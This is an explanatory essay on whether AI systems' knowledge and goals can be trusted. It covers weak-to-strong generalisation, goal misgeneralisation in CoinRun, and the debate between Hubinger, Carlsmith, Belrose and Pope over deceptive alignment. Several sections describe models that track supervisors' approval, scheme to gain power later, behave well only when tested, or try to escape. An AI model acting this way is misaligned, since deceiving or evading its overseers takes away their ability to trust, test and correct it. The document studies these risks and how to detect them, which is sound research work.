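Burns and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, studied a version of this problem with a small model in place of the human supervisors. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes the standard procedure. Researchers fine-tune a small model on correct labels, then use its labels, mistakes included, to fine-tune a larger pretrained model, the student. They also fine-tune the larger model on correct labels to find its ceiling, the performance it can reach with good supervision. The share of the performance gap recovered is

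(student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

For example, if the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the ceiling model 80%, the student has recovered 15 of the 20 percentage points, or 0.75 of the gap.

A student can do better than its supervisor if pretraining has already given it the necessary abilities. The supervisor's labels then only have to indicate which task to do. But the student could also learn to predict the supervisor's answers, including its mistakes, which would fit the labels better than the truth does. To discourage this, Burns and colleagues added a loss term that increases the student's confidence in its own predictions. This improved results on most of their datasets. It could also make a student more confident in its errors, since the term doesn't depend on which predictions are right.

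Later work has clarified when the method fails. *Co-Supervised Learning* (2024) reports that on an image task the recovered share was large when the supervisor was nearly as good as the student's ceiling, and fell steadily as the supervisor got worse. This is discouraging for the most important case, where a model is far more capable than the people training it. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives theoretical bounds for classification tasks, which imply that the supervisor must generalise well and be well calibrated, and that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes.

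The same paper proves that, for tasks with numerical outputs and under certain assumptions, a student's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount by which the two disagree. For example, suppose the right answer to two questions is 5, and the student's biases force it to give both the same answer. If the supervisor answers 7 and 5, the student fits these labels best by answering 6 and 6. The supervisor's squared error is 4 and the student's is 2, so the student's error is lower by 2, which is also the squared disagreement between them.

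If the supervisor answers 7 to both questions, the student can match it exactly and does, so it gains nothing. The student's bias removes errors that don't fit the pattern but keeps those that do. Similarly, Krestnikov's models partly rejected random errors but accepted a consistent false rule. Weak supervision is therefore least reliable when supervisors make systematic mistakes, such as a widely shared human misconception.

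Calculating the recovered share requires the correct answers, so researchers can measure it only on questions that someone can check. They then have to argue that the result also holds for questions that nobody can check.

### Why a good record may not settle the matter

A long record of right answers may give no support to that argument. Suppose there are two hypotheses about a model. On the first, it tracks the truth. On the second, it tracks a proxy, namely what its supervisors would accept as true. By Bayes' rule,

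new odds = old odds × P(result if it tracks the truth) / P(result if it tracks the proxy)

On questions that the supervisors can answer, the truth and the proxy give the same answer. If each hypothesis gives the model a 99% chance of answering such a question correctly, then 1,000 correct answers have probability 0.99^1,000 under both. The likelihood ratio is 1, so the odds do not change. The record shows that the model is reliable on questions of this kind, but not which mechanism produced the answers.

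A test of whether a model tracks the truth or a proxy has to include questions on which the two hypotheses predict different answers. Researchers could use questions that the supervisors usually get wrong but that someone else has settled independently, such as by an experiment whose result appeared after the model's training. Suppose the model would pass with probability 0.9 if it tracks the truth and 0.2 if it tracks the proxy. If the odds start even, a pass multiplies them by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5, and raises the probability that the model tracks the truth from 50% to 82%. A failure multiplies them by 0.1/0.8, or 1/8, and lowers the probability to 11%.

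The starting odds also matter, and they depend partly on which mechanism the network's biases favour. If the odds of tracking the truth were 1 to 9, passing one test would raise the probability from 10% to only 33%. Passing a second would raise it to 69% if the two tests were independent, which two questions about the same misconception would not be.

Examining the model's internal activity doesn't avoid this problem. Researchers can train a probe, a simple classifier that reads this activity, to distinguish true statements from false ones. Chalmers points out that they first need to know which statements are true, which is easy in an artificial domain such as Othello but much harder in realistic cases. A probe trained only on statements that people can check might detect truth or what people accept, and researchers couldn't tell which from its accuracy on those statements.

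Tests on which the hypotheses predict different results also lose their value if developers train on them. A model that tracks a proxy can then learn the answers, so its chance of passing rises from 0.2 towards 0.9. As the likelihood ratio falls towards 1, another pass changes the odds less.

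## Whether learned goals and values can be trusted

A chemist can check the boiling point a model gives for a compound by measuring it, but usually no measurement shows that a model pursues or approves of the wrong thing. Developers can only compare the model's behaviour with what they want, and a model with the wrong goal may behave exactly as they want on inputs like those it was trained on.

### A coin at the end of the level

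Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced such a model in CoinRun, a simple video game. They used reinforcement learning, in which a program (the agent) tries out actions and training strengthens those that lead to reward. The agent starts at the left of a level and avoids enemies and obstacles, and the only reward is 10 points for reaching a coin. The layout varied from level to level, but during training the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall.

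The researchers then put the coin in random places. The agent still crossed the levels skilfully, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, where an agent keeps its abilities in new conditions but pursues a different goal from the one its training rewarded.

The agent's skill carried over because every training level tested it in a new way. An agent that had memorised one sequence of jumps would have died in the next level and lost the reward. No level tested the goal, because "get the coin" and "go right" always earned the same reward. Training varied the layout but kept the coin in the same position, so the network's biases determined which goal it learned. In a related maze game, an agent was rewarded for reaching a yellow line. When it then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line, it went for the gem in 89% of 102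 trials, so it had learned the colour and not the shape.

Placing the coin randomly in just 2% of training levels made the agent go for it much more often, even though ignoring the coin in those levels would have reduced its training reward only slightly. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that a similar agent, trained with the coin always at the end, still picked up 59% of randomly placed coins. At that rate, an agent that only ran right would miss 41% of the coins in 2% of the levels, and so lose about 0.8% of its training reward.

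How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the task. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment and found that agents trained with coins in the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. But in a maze where the reward was a piece of cheese, Langosco and colleagues found that agents kept heading for the usual corner until the cheese had appeared across quite a large area.

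A low score could mean that the agent is pursuing the wrong goal or that it is incompetent. To tell the two apart, Langosco and colleagues compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal and if it were following fixed habits. In a small grid world, this method gave a probability of over 99.9% that an agent heading for the goal's old position was pursuing a goal, and 7% for an agent that got stuck. The method needs a list of possible goals with starting probabilities, and the calculation becomes infeasible in large environments.

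The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still uses the coin experiment to explain goal misgeneralisation. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes an example from a language model, DeepMind's Gopher, which was tested on evaluating algebraic expressions and could ask for the values of unknown variables. When an expression had none, Gopher asked a redundant question anyway, apparently because it had learned to ask at least one question before answering.

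Such errors can spread further in long tasks. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) says that a small difference between the intended and the learned objective can affect many of an agent's later actions before anyone detects it. One proposed remedy is to reward each step of the agent's reasoning as well as the final result. The review notes that the evidence for this remedy comes mainly from mathematics, and doesn't show that rewarding each step would detect an agent whose individual steps are sound but whose objective is wrong.

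### The argument for hidden aims

The CoinRun agent did not know that it was in training. A more capable model might, and it could then behave well for reasons of its own. In the talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argues that this is the likely outcome of training by default. One version of his argument has four premises:

1. A model that shares its developers' goal and a model that only pretends to share it behave identically in training, so inductive biases determine which one training produces.
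2. Hard enough training forces both models to understand what the developers want.
3. The pretending model can have almost any long-term goal, because behaving well now will help it to pursue that goal later.
4. Training favours models that are simple to specify, and the simplest long-term goal is simpler than the intended one.

Both models need the same knowledge of the world and the same ability to plan, so Hubinger compares only their goals. Suppose the intended goal takes 30 bits to specify, and the pretending model's goal, the simplest long-term one, takes 20. If each extra bit halves a model's probability, the pretending model is 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as likely. The gap widens as the intended goal becomes more complex.

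Hubinger also considers a model whose goal is a pointer, such as "whatever these people want". A pointer is shorter than a complete goal but hard to get exactly right. A duckling, for example, follows the first thing it sees, which may not be its mother.

Hubinger expects a similar result if the course of training matters more than the simplicity of the final model. Early on, a model learns rough proxies for the intended goal, such as "go right". Later, its understanding of what its developers want becomes more accurate than those proxies. Gradient descent could correct the proxies one by one, or it could turn them into long-term goals and leave the model to work out that it should behave well for now. He thinks the second change is simpler and improves performance sooner.

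However, a pretending model has to work out what its developers want and why it should comply, which takes extra computation.

In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) calls a model a schemer if it performs well in training to gain power later. He puts the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is trained with ordinary methods, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human. He is concerned mainly because a very wide range of goals would lead a model to scheme if scheming is a good way to gain power.

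He gives little independent weight to the argument from simplicity. Every capable model needs detailed concepts of honesty and human values, so a schemer is simpler only if pointing its goal at one concept takes less complexity than pointing it at another. He guesses that the disadvantage of the extra reasoning outweighs this advantage. Even a small increase in loss could be enough. If training worked like Bayesian updating and the extra reasoning raised the loss by 0.001 bits per example, a 10-bit advantage would disappear after 10,000 examples.

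Carlsmith also doubts that scheming would protect a model's goals, because training might keep changing them. Until a model understands its situation, training penalises any goal that leads the model to give up reward.

### Counting goals and weighing them

In *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (2024), Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object that counting possible goals gives no evidence about which one training will select. They apply the counting argument to a network trained on 992 sums of four-digit numbers. There are 100 million such sums, and almost every function that fits the 992 gets nearly all the others wrong. Such networks still generalise to new sums, which they should fail to do if counting were a good guide. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

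*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, makes the related point that "a random goal" has no definite meaning until someone describes how training chooses goals. It illustrates this with a random chord, a straight line from one point on a circle to another. The chance that the chord is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle depends on how someone chooses the chord. The chance is 1/3 if they pick its two ends at random, 1/2 if they pick a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if they pick its midpoint at random.

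A commenter replied that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of possible goals. The post's author answered that very few of the DNA sequences that could produce an animal as intelligent as a mouse would give it legs, yet evolution has often produced animals with legs.

Hubinger and others replied to Belrose and Pope that one should count programs instead of functions. Suppose a program has 20 bits of memory. If a general rule uses 8 of them, the other 12 can take any values, so 4,096 programs contain the rule. If a table of memorised answers uses 15, only 32 programs contain the table. Counting programs gives more weight to simple rules and correctly predicts that networks will generalise. The example of the sums is then no longer an objection to the argument for hidden aims, but that argument now depends on what is simple for a real network.

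The same discussion also covered the coin experiment. Many strange rules would fit the 2% of levels with moved coins, yet the agent learned to seek the coin, so counting the rules that fit would have been a poor guide to what it learned. The reply was that the CoinRun agent could not plan a deception. For a model that can, every long-term goal fits the training record, because behaving well for now serves every such goal.

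This reply assumes that a model's goal is separate from the rest of its workings, so almost any other goal could replace it. Belrose and Pope doubt this. They argue that a goal is a way of describing patterns in a system's behaviour, and that a network able to pursue any goal would waste capacity on abilities it never used in training. Hubinger himself offers the separation only as a convenient picture. If Belrose and Pope are right, most versions of the simplicity argument fail. But a model without a separate goal can still misgeneralise, since the CoinRun agent ran past the coin whether or not its network stored "go right" anywhere.

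They also argue that networks favour functions for which small changes in input produce small changes in output, while a schemer must change its behaviour dramatically when it notices a chance to escape. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a person with one constant aim may also act very differently when an opportunity arises. In *Deceptive Alignment is <1% Likely by Default*, Wheaton argues from the properties a deceptive model would need, starting with goal-directed behaviour.

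Experiments could narrow the gap between these estimates. If Hubinger's argument is right, hidden aims should become more common as the intended goal becomes more complex. Researchers could train many small models on goals of increasing complexity, each paired with a simple long-term goal that fits the training data equally well, and count how often the models learn this rival goal instead. If the extra reasoning that the rival goal requires is a serious handicap, models given less time to reason should learn it less often. Repeating each run from different starting weights would show how much the result depends on the course of training.

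Existing measurements of inductive bias don't show whether learned goals can be trusted. Hubinger cites Mingard and colleagues' comparison of trained networks with randomly drawn ones, but those networks were small and their test images resembled the training images. Language models also begin fine-tuning with biases acquired in pretraining. In the experiments on emergent misalignment, a broad change in character seemed easier to reach than a narrow change in behaviour, though the broad change isn't obviously simpler in the abstract. Researchers would therefore have to measure which goals a pretrained model adopts easily.

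### Values learned from human writing

Much of what a language model learns about right and wrong comes from human writing, so doubts about human values also apply to the model. If Street is right that natural selection shaped our values without tracking independent moral truths, training on human writing gives a model no separate way to learn them.

A model might still correct some of individual writers' errors. If moral judgements behave like the arithmetic in Krestnikov's experiments, training could filter out one writer's grudge against a neighbour. It would be much less likely to filter out a bias towards one's own group, because so many writers share it.

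Even if human moral beliefs are sound, or moral truth depends on human attitudes, the model may have learned only how people talk. Training a model to predict text rewards it for writing a convincing apology whether the speaker is sorry or lying. The model can therefore learn which acts people call cruel without becoming less likely to help with them.

We need different evidence to tell whether a model matches people's moral judgments and whether those judgments are right. Suppose people are right about 80% of some set of yes-or-no moral questions, and a model gives the human answer 95% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, the model is right 77% of the time (0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.05). Developers can measure the 95% by comparing the model's answers with people's, and better training may raise it. But even a perfect match would be no evidence that people are right 80% of the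 time rather than 50%.

Training on human approval can also widen the gap between what a model says and what it does. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing evaluators that their answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. The researchers could detect this because the questions had known answers. On questions of value, the evaluators' approval is often the only standard available, so researchers would often be unable to tell whether a model had become wiser or only more persuasive.

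### When separately trained models agree

Agreement between models could provide a check on their moral judgements if their errors were independent. Suppose five such models each answer 80% of yes-or-no moral questions correctly, and all five classify a certain act as wrong. If the odds start even, each answer multiplies the odds that the act is wrong by 4. The five answers together multiply the odds by 1,024, so the chance that the models are right is 99.9%.

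Shared errors remove nearly all of this gain. Suppose a bias in the common training data leads all five models to the same wrong answer on 15% of questions, and each model is independently right 94% of the time on the rest. Each model is still right about 80% of the time overall. But all five are right on 62% of questions and all five are wrong on 15%, so when they agree, they are right only 81% of the time, barely more often than one model alone.

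Separately trained language models often learn from overlapping text and have similar architectures, so their errors are unlikely to be independent, and agreement between them can mislead. In the coin experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained agents from several random starting points, and the agents consistently ran to the end of the level. This agreement was good evidence about the biases of the networks and the training levels, but it was no evidence that the agents had learned the right goal.

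Disagreement between models trained on the same data can be more informative than agreement, because it shows that something other than the data, such as the order of the examples, determined how each model generalised. Hubinger mentions experiments on BERT, an early language model, in which versions fine-tuned on the same data sometimes generalised very differently.

Agreement between models is better evidence when they have less in common. If models trained on the writings of societies with little contact produced the same verdict, a quirk of one culture's texts would be an unlikely explanation. Their agreement would not answer Street's argument, because the writers would still share an evolutionary history.

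### Cases that separate the intended goal from its rivals

The most direct test of a model's goal uses situations in which the intended goal and a rival call for different actions, such as levels with the coin in the middle. The result must be compared with a baseline before it counts as evidence that the model has even partly learned the intended goal. In *CoinRun*, a trained agent picked up 59% of moved coins and a baseline agent picked up 55.5%, and the paper suggests that the difference may only reflect the trained agent's skill at avoiding monsters and lava. A second method in the same paper let an agent continue learning in the new levels without any information about reward there, and that agent did go back for the coin.

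*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) includes such cases in training. Minimax regret aims to minimise an agent's largest shortfall from the best possible score, so levels that distinguish two goals can strongly affect training even when they are rare. The researchers also checked that agents with low scores were competently pursuing the rival goal rather than just failing. The method needs a correct score for every level, and developers usually don't have one for values.

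Passing a test is evidence against the rival goal that the test was designed to detect, in cases like those tested, but other rival goals may remain. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) proves that if the training situations fit two substantially different goals, training can produce an agent that competently pursues the wrong one in new situations. The proof doesn't establish how often this happens.

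Testing is harder when the model can recognise the test. If it would behave well under test whatever its goal, a pass doesn't change the odds that it has the intended goal, as in the Bayesian calculation for factual claims. Carlsmith suggests making real opportunities to escape harder to distinguish from traps. A pass would then be some evidence of the intended goal, because a model with a hidden aim would sometimes try to escape during a test.

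### Further training and inspection

Another test measures which rule a model would learn from new data that fit two, such as answering honestly and pleasing the user. Researchers could fine-tune copies of the model on thirty conversations in which the honest answer is also the one the user hopes for, then test them on conversations in which the honest answer is unwelcome. They should also train other copies on examples that fit only one of the rules, to check that the model can learn either. If the first copies mostly stay honest, the model's biases favour honesty over pleasing the user when the new data fit both.

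That would still leave the model's present goals uncertain, since a model's present behaviour can differ from what its later learning would suggest. This seemed to happen in the model that Tice and colleagues pretrained on accounts of bad AI behaviour. The result may also depend on the training method, because a method that leaves much of the network unchanged may hide what the model would otherwise learn.

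The third approach is to look for the goal inside the network. Langosco and colleagues could do this because their agent had an "actor" that chose its moves and a "critic" that estimated how much reward was coming. The critic's estimate was much higher at the end of the level than elsewhere, and a visible coin made no discernible difference to it. This correctly suggested that the agent was not seeking the coin, but it also suggested that the agent's goal was to reach the wall at the end. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent ran through it and kept going right all 114 times it got there, although the critic's estimate was highest just before the wall.

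Finding a representation of a goal is therefore weak evidence that it controls behaviour. Researchers learn more by changing the representation and watching what the model does, as Wang and colleagues did with the misalignment feature in GPT-4o. If the behaviour changes, the representation affects it in the situations tested. In other situations, a different part of the network might control behaviour, as the actor did once the wall was open.
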